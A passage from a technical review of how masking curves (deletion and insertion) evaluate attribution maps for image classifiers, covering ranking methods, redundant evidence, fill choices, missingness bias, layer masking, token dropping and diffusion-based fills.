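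The average curve can mislead even when the ranking is perfect. If the classifier relies on parts jointly in half the images and redundantly in the other half, the average drops to 0.50 after one step, stays there, and falls to 0.05 at the end. Its mean height is again 0.50, but no single image has a curve of that shape.

Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. People may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, which makes the group seem to learn gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces the problem to the 1930s and makes the same point about animals, many of which go from naïve to expert quickly.

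A large sample doesn't reduce the variation between images. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 images, which gave very narrow confidence intervals around their mean AOPC scores, but the scores of individual images varied widely. They note that earlier work had reported only the means. The ranking of the maps also changed from image to image. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (the same ranking for every image), the most consistent version of any measure reached 0.48, below the 0.65 they take as a minimum for reliability.

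A simple remedy is to record the largest single drop for each image before averaging. In the example, this drop is 0.91 for concentrated reliance, regardless of where the map ranks the decisive part, and 0.23 for additive reliance. Joint and redundant reliance also produce one drop of 0.91, so the insertion curve and the random control are still needed to distinguish them from concentrated reliance.

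### The fill changes the curve too

The fill has been neutral so far, but a fill that lowers the logit can turn a flat curve into a gradual one without any change in the classifier or the ranking. Suppose every masked part lowers the logit by 1 because the fill looks unlike anything in a picture of a woodpecker. The redundant classifier's deletion curve now runs 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27, 0.12 and then almost zero. This matches the additive classifier's curve under a neutral fill until the last step. The insertion curves also match, except at the blank image. The random control doesn't reveal the fill's effect because the parts are still interchangeable.

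*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that both curves depend on the baseline and the replacement value. The shape of a masking curve depends on the model, the ranking and the fill. Unless there is independent reason to trust the ranking and the fill, the shape cannot show whether the model relies on a few parts.

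## How parts are ranked, and whether a good curve shows the ranking is right

A masking curve is only as informative as its ranking, and every ranking method can miss parts that the classifier uses. The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need, which researchers usually measure in runs of the classifier.

### Ranking methods and their costs

Gradient maps need the least computation, because one forward and one backward pass through the network score every pixel. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of masking, which is a large change. Integrated Gradients partly addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplying the average by each pixel's total change. This typically takes about 50 passes.

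Class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, usually use the last convolutional layer, where an image 224 pixels wide has been reduced to a grid of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that enlarging these maps to full size obscures fine detail. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a woodpecker's eye and beak may share a single score. Earlier layers have grids of about 56 by 56 cells, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class.

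The remaining methods need only the classifier's output. Masking one part at a time, as an occlusion map does, gives part $Q$ the score

$$\Delta(Q) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus Q})$$

where $x_{\setminus Q}$ is the image with only that part masked. An image $L$ pixels wide, cut into squares $w$ pixels wide, takes $1 + (L/w)^2$ runs, which is 50 for squares of 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image.

Random-mask averaging, the idea behind RISE, hides many parts at once and needs hundreds or thousands of runs. Greedy re-ranking masks the part whose removal does the most damage, tests all the remaining parts again on the altered image, and repeats. With $n$ parts this takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ runs, or 19,306 for a 14 by 14 grid. The most direct approach is to search for the order that gives the best area under the curve.

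### When the evidence has a spare copy

Masking one part at a time fails when another part can substitute for it. For example, a woodpecker classifier might need either the head or the wing and ignore the other four parts. Its logit is $-3 + 6\max(v_1, v_2)$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 1 if the head and the wing, respectively, are visible and 0 otherwise. The best deletion order masks these two first, so the logit drops from 3 to $-3$ at the second step. The table gives the score each method would assign and the average step at which the logit drops if the method breaks ties at random.

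| Ranking method | Head | Wing | Each other part | Average step of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one part at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Greedy re-ranking | 0 at first | 0 at first | 0 | 3.33 |
| Random-mask averaging | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Revealing one part at a time | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

If a classifier needs either the head or the wing and ignores the other four parts, masking just one of the two changes nothing because the other is still visible. All six parts therefore score zero, and their order is random. Greedy re-ranking starts with the same tie, but once it happens to mask the head or the wing, masking the other changes the prediction, so that part is ranked next.

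Random masks often hide one part of the pair, which reveals the effect of the other. This advantage shrinks as more parts can substitute for one another. The scores in the table assume that each part is visible in half the masks. If any one of six parts is enough, a part makes a difference only when the mask hides the other five, and its score falls to 6/32, or 0.19. A small sample of masks may not distinguish that score from noise.

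Revealing one part at a time on an empty image also finds the pair, but it misses parts that the classifier uses only in combination. If the classifier needs both the head and the wing, revealing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero. Masking one part at a time would find them.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, encountered the problem of spare copies in images too large to mask exhaustively, such as lymph node microscope slides of more than a billion pixels. Their method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), first masks each square of a 4 by 4 grid. If masking a square changes the score by more than 25% of the largest change at that level, the method splits that square into four and repeats the test, down to squares of about 8 pixels. A second stage uses 127 random masks to rank whatever the search left unresolved. On the slides, the whole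 procedure took a median of 176 runs.

The search saves work by never searching inside a square whose removal has little effect, but this also makes it miss redundant evidence. Danese and colleagues tested this on artificial scenes with several copies of a checkerboard target and a model that responds if any copy is visible. WaFR found one of two copies in one scene and one of four in another. It probably found even one because its threshold is relative, so it always continues into the square whose removal causes the largest change, however small.

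Trained networks gave a similar result. On scenes with two or four copies, WaFR, occlusion, RISE and another hierarchical method called h-Shap each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. It is a little surprising that RISE missed copies, since its random masks should give some credit to every copy, but the masks may be too coarse. In scenes 8,192 pixels wide with a single target, RISE's top-ranked pixel fell inside the target only 25% of the time, using about as many runs as WaFR.

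WaFR did much better when the copies were not interchangeable. It found at least 95% of the targets when there were up to 16 and the model averaged their scores. When the model took the lowest score, so that every target mattered, WaFR found 98.8% of 16 targets. The difficulty therefore did not come from the number of relevant places.

If the map highlights only one of two copies of the evidence, masking that copy leaves the score high because the classifier can still use the other. The deletion curve then stays flat until the ranking reaches the second copy, so a classifier that relies on two small sources of evidence can look as if it used the entire image.

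### Steps that swallow the evidence

The steps of an ordinary curve can also be too coarse for very large images. Danese and colleagues note that the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of such an image. The first step, at 1% of the pixels, can then remove all of it at once.

A checkerboard 16 pixels wide has 256 pixels. In an image 8,192 pixels wide, 1% is about 671,000 pixels. A map could rank more than 670,000 irrelevant pixels ahead of the target and still get the same curve as a perfect map. The curve would correctly show that the classifier depends on a small region but greatly overstate the region's size.

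Danese and colleagues therefore space the steps logarithmically, so that each masks a fixed multiple of the previous amount. In one of their tests, the amounts run from $2^{-18}$ to $2^{-4}$ of the image. On the image that is 8,192 pixels on each side, the smallest amount would be 256 pixels, exactly the area of the checkerboard. The area under such a curve gives as much weight to the step from 0.01% to 0.02% as to the step from 1% to 2%, so it can't be compared with the area under a curve drawn on a linear scale.

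### Comparing two classifiers

To find out which of two networks relies on fewer parts, researchers often apply the same attribution method to both and compare the curves. The method produces a different map for each network, so one curve may be flatter only because its map is worse, as in the six-part example where the decisive head is ranked last.

Results from Møller and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They measured the average share of an image that must be set to zero before the network changes its answer. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. Ra-NEM is the group's own map, which a second network learns to produce.

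| Map used for the ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% | 21.9 points |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% | 19.6 points |
| Ra-NEM | 16.8% | 21.2% | 4.4 points |

A researcher who used only RISE would conclude that ConvNeXt can lose nearly twice as much of the picture as ResNet50. Most of that difference disappears with the best of the three maps. Møller and colleagues say RISE performs poorly on ConvNeXt and on vision transformers, and suggest that its smooth, rounded maps suit some convolutional networks better than networks that cut the image into patches.

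One remedy is to give both networks the same ranking, such as a fixed order of semantic parts. This removes the difference between maps, although a ranking taken from one network may favour that network (the section on architectures covers such cross-tests). Another remedy is to repeat the comparison with several types of map. In the table above, ConvNeXt is higher with all three maps, so the direction of the difference looks reasonably secure, though its size does not.

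The most demanding remedy is to search for the steepest curve each network allows. Every figure in the table is an upper limit, because a better ranking might have changed the answer with fewer pixels. Writing $A(f, \sigma)$ for the deletion area of network $f$ under order $\sigma$,

$$\min_{\sigma'} A(f, \sigma') \le A(f, \sigma)$$

for any order the experimenter happens to try. Even 49 patches have about $6 \times 10^{62}$ possible orders, so no search can be complete. Two networks should at least get the same search effort, since the one that gets more is likely to look more dependent on a few parts.

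### When the map and the test measure the same thing

Researchers also use the curve to judge the map that ranks the parts, but a good curve can then be partly circular. An occlusion map ranks first the part whose removal lowers the classifier's score most. The deletion test then removes that part and, if it uses the same parts and the same fill, records the same drop. Under those conditions, no other ranking can give a lower score after the first step, or after any step if the parts contribute additively. Another ranking can do better only if the parts interact, and only from the second step on.

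This advantage depends on how closely the test matches the method. Danese and colleagues scored occlusion maps on ResNet-50 by removing 1% of the pixels at a time, ignoring the squares used to make the maps. The deletion area was 0.192, worse than the 0.152 for removing pixels in random order, probably because the random pixels were scattered, as with the leaf photographs. On insertion, occlusion did much better than random order, scoring 0.655 against 0.352.

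A clearer case of circularity comes from Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, who built quantum and optical image classifiers for which they can calculate the contributions exactly. These classifiers process the picture linearly until the final measurement, which squares the result. If $a$ is the list of encoded pixel values, a class's probability above its share for an uninformative input is $a^\top M a / Z$, where the matrix $M$ describes the classifier and $Z$ the total light that arrives. The contribution of value $i$ is

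$$e_i = \frac{a_i (Ma)_i}{Z}$$

and these contributions add up to the whole. Setting value $i$ to zero lowers the numerator by

$$2Z e_i - M_{ii}a_i^2$$

so an occlusion score is twice the contribution apart from a correction that is usually small. Gradient times input, with $Z$ held fixed, is exactly $2Ze_i$. The three methods therefore rank the pixels in nearly the same order.

The deletion test gave nearly the same result for all three rankings. On 300 small photographs in ten classes, one trained optical classifier had an accuracy of 73.0%. Removing the top 5% of pixels reduced it to 8.7% with the exact contributions, 9.0% with gradient times input and 9.3% with occlusion. Removing the pixels that carried the most light reduced it only to 55.0%. Tongloy and Jomtarak acknowledge that the test does not single out their map. They also acknowledge that the test is close to the map's own definition,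 because deleting a pixel sets it to zero, the same value from which the contributions are calculated.

The test confirmed the order of the pixels, but no deletion curve could have shown that the contributions add up to the probability. Tongloy and Jomtarak prove that algebraically. Domeniconi and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a Grad-CAM++ map. Raising every value to the power of one eighth made the map look much more diffuse but left the order unchanged, and a score based on masking curves stayed at 0.71.

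### Maps trained to score well

A program can optimise the curve directly. Ranking pixels is a problem for the usual training methods because a small change in a map's values either leaves the order unchanged or makes two pixels swap places abruptly. Møller and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to the ranking and approximating the selection of the top $k$ pixels with a smooth function. For each training image, their program draws a random $k$, so that training covers the whole curve. It then gives the classifier only the top $k$ pixels of the current map and adjusts the map-making network to raise the class probability.

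Møller and colleagues report the insertion area minus the deletion area, averaged over four classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ra-NEM scored 0.494, compared with 0.423 for an earlier learned map and 0.422 for RISE. IBA scored 0.455, but its average covers only the three convolutional networks. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. They suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map from experience without testing it on the image at hand, and so sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

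Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network to produce maps on a similar principle, using a smooth approximation of sorting. For a vision transformer on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, their method (AHA) had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, averaged over three fills. Three further optimisation steps on each test image improved these to 0.121 and 0.649. The best competitor, which drops random subsets of patches and does not optimise the curve, had 0.142 and 0.638, so it beat basic AHA on insertion.

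Schinagl and colleagues chose not to optimise individual pixels because the program could learn to use fine artefacts that exploit weaknesses in the network's architecture, and score well without finding the evidence. Instead, they rank regions on a grid, vary the grid's size and position during training, and penalise isolated peaks. They describe deletion and insertion as proxy measures of an explanation's quality.

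Such maps are trained to produce a good curve, so a good curve is weak evidence of anything else. Møller and colleagues also scrambled the classifier's weights and found almost no rank correlation (0.051) between the maps made before and after, so the maps depend on the classifier and not only on the object's outline. Schinagl and colleagues report that AHA also does well with a different fill and on a benchmark of segmented objects. These checks rule out some failures, but they do not show whether the classifier reaches its answer in the normal way when given only the top-ranked pixels.

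### Pathway rerouting

Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They built EQO, an optimiser for the insertion curve, without restricting how it could raise the score. EQO creates a series of soft masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, each nested inside the next, and adjusts them to maximise the class logit. The map is the average of these masks.

They then looked inside the classifier. For each intact photograph, they switched off channels in the last block of features, always taking the one that hurt most, until the class probability fell below half its original value. These channels supported the normal prediction. With them still off, Zhang and McMillan drew the insertion curve again and calculated

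$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area with the supporting channels off}}{\text{insertion area with all channels on}}$$

A high $\rho$ means that, on the partly revealed images, the classifier hardly needs the features it needed for the intact photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this *pathway rerouting*. They also gave the optimiser an all-black image, which contains no evidence of any object, and recorded how often the optimiser could still make the classifier predict a requested class. Their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet follow.

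| Map | Insertion area | Deletion area | $\rho$ | Success from black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not tested |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO, looser filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

The unconstrained map has by far the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. It also kept 82% of its insertion area after the supporting channels were switched off, even though this cut the probability for the intact photographs by at least half. On VGG16 it kept 79%. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any map, so the drop for the other methods comes from losing particular features.

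The filters in the last two rows block optimisation steps that would push a unit inside the network away from its state on the intact photograph. The strict filter blocks changes in both directions, while the looser one only stops inactive units from switching on. With either filter, the insertion area is still higher than Grad-CAM's, and success from a black image is almost zero. A large part of the unconstrained map's lead therefore came from rerouting, but careful optimisation can still find a better ranking than the standard maps.

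Zhang and McMillan caution that every partly revealed image changes the network's internal state to some extent, and that no particular value of $\rho$ marks the point where a map becomes misleading. The measure also depends on which layer they examine and on setting channels to zero. On a vision transformer, a version of the measure that masks image patches gave the unconstrained map 0.453, slightly lower than two established methods, although the black-image test still succeeded 99.5% of the time. One of the filtered variants on VGG16 had an ordinary $\rho$ of 0.424 but still made the network classify black images as the requested class in 95.2% of cases. They show that a very high insertion area can come from rerouting, but give no single number that detects it.

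The harder a program searches over individual pixels for the steepest curve, the more likely it is to find patterns that drive the network's output but aren't evidence in the photograph. Searching over whole patches or semantic parts makes this less likely.

### Tests with known answers

Another way to check a map is to create a situation in which the experimenter knows the right answer. A common version places four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and asks for a map of one class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct photograph:

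$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$ and $x_i$ is the photograph of the class in question. An even spread gives 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that attribution outside the correct photograph in the grid is not always an error. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the score of the other, and a map that marks both is then faithful. Their DiFull test passes each photograph through the network separately and gives each its own classification head. The other three photographs then cannot influence the score, so any attribution to them is certainly an error. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the heads and lets some information leak across the borders between photographs, as in an ordinary network.

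Rao and colleagues ran these tests on VGG11 and ResNet18 with photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. In the disconnected settings, they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. A map that highlights anything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can have affected the score. Some methods marked disconnected photographs. The test penalizes maps for marking photographs that could not have affected the score, but it doesn't check which parts of the correct photograph they mark, so a map can score perfectly by marking all of it.

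Rao and colleagues also found that some well-known differences between methods come from where in the network researchers apply them. Grad-CAM usually explains only the final layers, an easier task than tracing the score back to the pixels. When they applied all the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them almost disappeared.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics by scoring deliberately useless maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of these maps gives every pixel 0.5, except for a single 0 and a single 1. It scored well on a popular metric called Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Multiplying by 0.5 only darkens the picture, so the classifier still recognises it. The map also scored well on ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other measures to catch useless maps.

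ROAD did not give it a misleadingly good score. ROAD masks 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, both lowest-first and highest-first, and averages the gap between the two orders' scores. It is a short form of the degradation score that fills in masked pixels more carefully, so a masking curve was one of the metrics that passed. Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with ROAD in the combined score and call the result ARCC.

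To compare the metrics with known answers, they made a separate set of artificial images. Each shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded *Where's Waldo?* background. All six classes draw their backgrounds from the same pool, so the background cannot help the classifier, which reached about 99% accuracy. Of the metrics they tried, ARCC agreed best with how closely a map matched the true shape. On FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop correlated least with the known answers on both sets.

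The known answer in the first set is not certain, because the classifier must be using the shape but may need only a corner to recognise a square. A map that marked just that corner would lose points even if the classifier used nothing else. Comparing a map's values with a filled outline also favours a metric that takes those values into account, such as ARCC, over one that does not, such as ROAD. The FunnyBirds score comes from removing parts, so its agreement with a masking metric is not fully independent evidence either.

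### Disagreement among metrics, and the case for the curves

A map that scores well on one metric often scores poorly on another. Tomsett and colleagues found that even within masking tests, the ranking of maps changed with the order of masking and from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues compared a larger set of metrics and concluded that the metrics seem to measure different underlying properties. They also found that results on one data set do not necessarily carry over to another.

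More recent studies also find that deletion and insertion can rank the same maps differently. In Zhang and McMillan's comparison on ResNet50, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion area of all the maps (0.065) but the worst insertion area (0.154).

In the tests by Danese and colleagues on ResNet-50, RISE had the highest insertion area of thirteen masking-based maps (0.736), but on grids of four photographs only 28% of its attribution fell in the correct photograph, barely more than an even spread would give. This is because RISE scores are average probabilities, so they are never negative, and the small scores across a large background add up. On photographs of industrial defects, only 2.1% of RISE's attribution fell within the box around the defect, but this rose to 58.5% when Danese and colleagues kept just the top 0.1% of pixels. The order of the pixels was therefore much better than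 the totals suggested. A masking curve depends only on that order, so RISE's poor grid score is not a good reason to avoid using it as a ranking.

No metric settles the matter, and people's judgments of which maps look right may not be reliable either. Domeniconi and colleagues argue that people may mark down a faithful map for highlighting a cue they did not expect, as in the example of the car and the road. Tongloy and Jomtarak found such a cue when their maps showed that the classifier was using a dark frame around the pictures in one class.

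Masking curves need no human labels, and they measure real changes in the classifier's output. Zhang and McMillan, who exposed the weakness of insertion with their optimiser, still regard control over the output as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful map.

Circularity also matters much less when the question is about the classifier. If masking a few parts makes the score collapse, then a small set of parts with that effect exists, regardless of how the experimenter found it. In the test by Møller and colleagues, setting an average of 16.8% of the image to zero was enough to change ResNet50's answer, and this remains true even if Ra-NEM explains the network poorly. The result doesn't show whether the answer changed because the evidence was gone or because of the zeros that replaced it.

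## What replaces a masked region

A fill should remove any information in the masked part that the classifier could use, while leaving a picture the classifier can still process normally, and these goals conflict. Information that survives the masking keeps the score too high and makes the curve too flat. If the fill makes the picture too strange, the score falls for reasons unrelated to the masked part, and the curve is too steep.

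Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested a range of common fills for both properties. They measured information removal by how far the network's average logits fell as the fill covered more of the image, and strangeness by the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal features. No common fill did well on both, and the fills that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

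### How each fill bends the curve

Black is a colour, so a black fill can affect the score, although it is popular because a value of zero seems neutral. *Faithfulness under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat doesn't remove the blackness and may even raise the score, which flattens the curve. When the fill colour instead suggests a rival class, the score for the right class falls faster than the lost evidence alone would explain. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports that under black masking a ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. The same network did slightly better with the mean colour, a grey, but grey is no more neutral for a class such as obelisks.

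Blur keeps the colours and rough shapes of the region it covers. A classifier that recognizes a woodpecker by a red patch on its head may still find the patch after blurring, which makes the curve too flat. Replacing the pixels with noise removes the original completely but adds a fine grain that few photographs have, which tends to make the curve too steep. Adding noise on top of the pixels leaves the original underneath. As Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, a network that tolerates such noise may show no drop even if it relies heavily on the part.

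Generated content comes from a program that fills the masked region with a plausible continuation of the visible picture. This avoids black patches and grain, but the program may restore the part that was masked. If the mask hides a dog's snout, the program will most likely draw another snout.

A classifier should give every class about the same score when an image is made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on such images for eight common fills, and it confidently predicted some class for most of them. The classifier is therefore often responding to the fill itself at the end of a deletion curve and at the start of an insertion curve.

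### Eleven fills and one network

Picard and colleagues then tested how much the fill matters when deletion scores are used to judge attribution maps. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet images with 11 fills. Five were single colours: black, a random colour, the data set's mean colour, its median colour, and the image's own mean colour. Two were noise, two shuffled the masked pixels either across the whole image or within a small area, and two scrambled the strengths or the positions of the image's spatial frequencies.

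The ranking of the attribution methods changed considerably from one fill to the next, although the network and the maps stayed the same. A researcher could therefore make a favourite method look good by choosing a suitable fill. Deletion rankings for a vision transformer were equally unstable across nine fills.

The same problem already exists in a linear classifier, where the mathematics is simple. Suppose the score is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, with a weight $w_i$ for each pixel value $x_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c_i$ lowers the score by

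$$w_i\,(x_i - c_i)$$

and the deletion area is smallest when the pixels with the largest drops go first. The best ranking therefore depends on the fill. Take a bright patch with value 0.9 and weight 2, and a dark eye with value 0.1 and weight −3, so that a darker eye raises the score. Black fill ($c = 0$) lowers the score by 1.8 at the patch but raises it by 0.3 at the eye. White fill ($c = 1$) raises the score by 0.2 at the patch and lowers it by 2.7 at the eye. Black cannot remove a feature that consists of being dark.

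Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with zero fill, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE give the best possible order, and that order ranks the pixels by $w_i x_i$. When uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to the masked pixels instead, they state that the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; both rank the pixels by $w_i$ alone.

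The second proof seems to have the direction reversed. Adding positive noise raises the score by $w_i/2$ on average, so the deletion area is smallest when the pixels with the lowest weights receive noise first. The conclusion that the two fills require different rankings still holds. In the experiments with real networks, however, noise replaced the pixels instead of being added to them. For a linear classifier, the best ranking under this replacement is a third one, by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$.

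On the ResNet50, insertion rankings were much more stable across fills than deletion rankings. On the transformer, insertion rankings depended far more on the fill than they had on the ResNet50, and were only slightly more stable than deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues argue that the stability on the ResNet50 is misleading. They identified the steps that supply 80% of the area under each curve and measured how unusual the images at those steps were. For insertion, this 80% came mostly from images far from the training data, while for deletion it came mostly from images close to it. Insertion would then mainly give the highest score to whichever map restores a recognizable picture soonest, regardless of the fill. Other researchers had proposed the difference between the insertion and deletion areas as a stable alternative, but Picard and colleagues found that it also changed with the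 fill.

This supports Gevaert and colleagues' choice to stop deletion at 15% of the pixels. The early steps can still be unreliable, because even a few masked patches can mislead some networks.

Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for each network. A program searches for an image that produces no activity in the layer just before the output, so that only the network's built-in constants affect the scores. To keep the image reasonably natural, the program fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the data set and changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns fall:

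$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer. In their tests, this fill gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data than the standard fills did.

The search only considers images made entirely of fill, whereas nearly every image in a masking curve combines fill with photograph. The nine networks tested also produced very different fills. A study comparing two classifiers would therefore have to give each its own fill, and the different fills could cause part of any difference between the curves.

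### Crosswords and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term *missingness bias* for errors caused by the masked regions themselves rather than by the loss of what they showed. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50. As they blacked out more patches, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

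Blacking out patches changed the classifier's predictions quickly, even when the least relevant patches were masked first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the object. A deletion curve made this way falls steeply for almost any ranking of the patches, so it cannot show that the classifier relies on a few parts.

The bias also made it hard to tell good attribution maps from bad ones. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that switches parts of an image on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. For the ResNet-50, they masked the top-ranked patches from each of four maps: its own LIME map, a map from a copy of the network trained with a different seed, a map from a vision transformer, and a random map. Masking changed the network's answer at about the same rate with all four maps.

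With a vision transformer, the experimenter can remove a region without filling it. The model cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a *token*, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its attention layers can process any number of tokens, so the experimenter can leave some out. Because this happens before the first layer, the remaining tokens cannot carry information about the missing patches' contents, unlike the slots in the artwork study by Behrad and colleagues.

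When the tokens for masked regions were dropped, ViT-S, a small transformer, kept its original answers after losing large parts of the image, and when its answers did change, they stayed related to the object. Masking guided by its own LIME map changed its answers faster than masking guided by the other three maps. The main comparisons changed both the network and the masking method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from dropping tokens.

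Convolutional networks can't leave out patches, because their filters slide over a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's *layer masking* approximates the same effect by applying the mask inside the network:

1. Before each convolution, set the masked cells to zero.
2. Fill a narrow band along the mask's edge with the average of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge.
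3. Apply the convolution, and mark an output cell as visible if any of its inputs was visible.
4. At the end, average the features over the visible cells only.

They compared this with black and grey fills on a ResNet-50, masking patches of 16 by 16 pixels in three orders. The ranking came from *Salient ImageNet*, an existing set of maps of the important regions in ImageNet photographs. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, so a lower value means that masking reduced accuracy more.

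| Masking | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey fill, masking random patches hurt accuracy more than masking the most important ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or crossword, whereas the important patches lie next to each other and form one block. With layer masking, masking the most important patches first hurt accuracy more, as expected. The ranking of patches was the same for every masking method, so a researcher who used black fill and a random control would have wrongly concluded that the map was worse than chance. The same effect may also have contributed to earlier results in which random order beat a plausible map, such as those on leaf photographs.

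When Balasubramanian and Feizi divided the images into irregular segments that follow colours and edges, masking the most important segments first did the most damage even with black fill. The reversal therefore depended on the square grid as well as the fill colour. The next section covers how mask outlines can also contain information about the class.

Layer masking may be biased in the other direction. The rule in step 3 makes the visible area grow with every layer, so small holes close and information from their surroundings spreads into them. With many scattered patches, the later layers may work on an almost complete feature map. This could make the curve flatter than if the parts were truly absent.

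### What newer models show

The networks in both studies date from 2022 or earlier, and newer training methods have changed how classifiers respond to masks. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 handled masking much better when its training images had included grey patches. So when black squares make a classifier label a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, the error is partly due to older training methods.

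Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, tested a newer network, DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabeled images. They fine-tuned it to recognize 196 types of car, then covered parts of the cars with irregular shapes filled with plain grey or with foliage, smoke or rubble cut from real photographs.

Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than smoke or grey. Attribution maps may explain why. With grey fill, the highlighted areas stayed on the visible parts of the car, but with foliage and rubble they often moved to the covering material. A fill made of natural material therefore isn't necessarily neutral, even though foliage is far more common in photographs than a flat grey shape. However, cut-outs pasted onto a car don't make a natural photograph, so a fill that blends in might still reduce accuracy less than grey.

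Token dropping is still used. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) rank tokens by dropping them one at a time and measuring how much confidence falls. In one test they masked the 20 highest-ranked of 196 tokens, about a tenth of the image. Confidence fell by an average of 0.20 in a transformer trained with labels, 0.21 in one pre-trained with DINO, and 0.08 in one pre-trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden patches.

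These drops are modest. The small drop for MAE might mean that its evidence is more redundant, or that training with masked patches made the network more robust to missing patches. The ranking could also be a cause, since dropping one token at a time misses evidence that is duplicated in other tokens.

Kang and colleagues also compared token dropping with Gaussian noise on 4,375 images. Both tests measured whether the network depended more on the object or on its surroundings, and their results differed on between 20% and 41% of images. The tests also differed in how much they changed at once, since the token test removed one patch at a time while the noise test disturbed the whole object or the whole background. The disagreement is therefore an upper limit on what the choice between noise and dropped tokens could explain.

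### Rebuilding the picture with a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues propose FUD (Faithfulness Under the Distribution) to fill the masked area with realistic content that doesn't support the class under study. It relies on a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a natural-looking image in many small steps. For each mask size, the procedure is:

1. Keep the pixels that the attribution map ranks highest and replace the others with random noise.
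2. Run the diffusion model, copying the original values of the kept pixels back in after every step.
3. In the last 5% of the steps, also push the new content away from the class.
4. Run the classifier on the finished image and record its confidence in the class.

During the last steps, the masked pixels move in the direction

$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the unfinished image and $y$ is the class. The first term, from the diffusion model, makes the image more natural. The second, from the tested classifier's own gradient, makes the class less likely. FUD adds it late because the classifier's gradients mean little while the image is still mostly noise.

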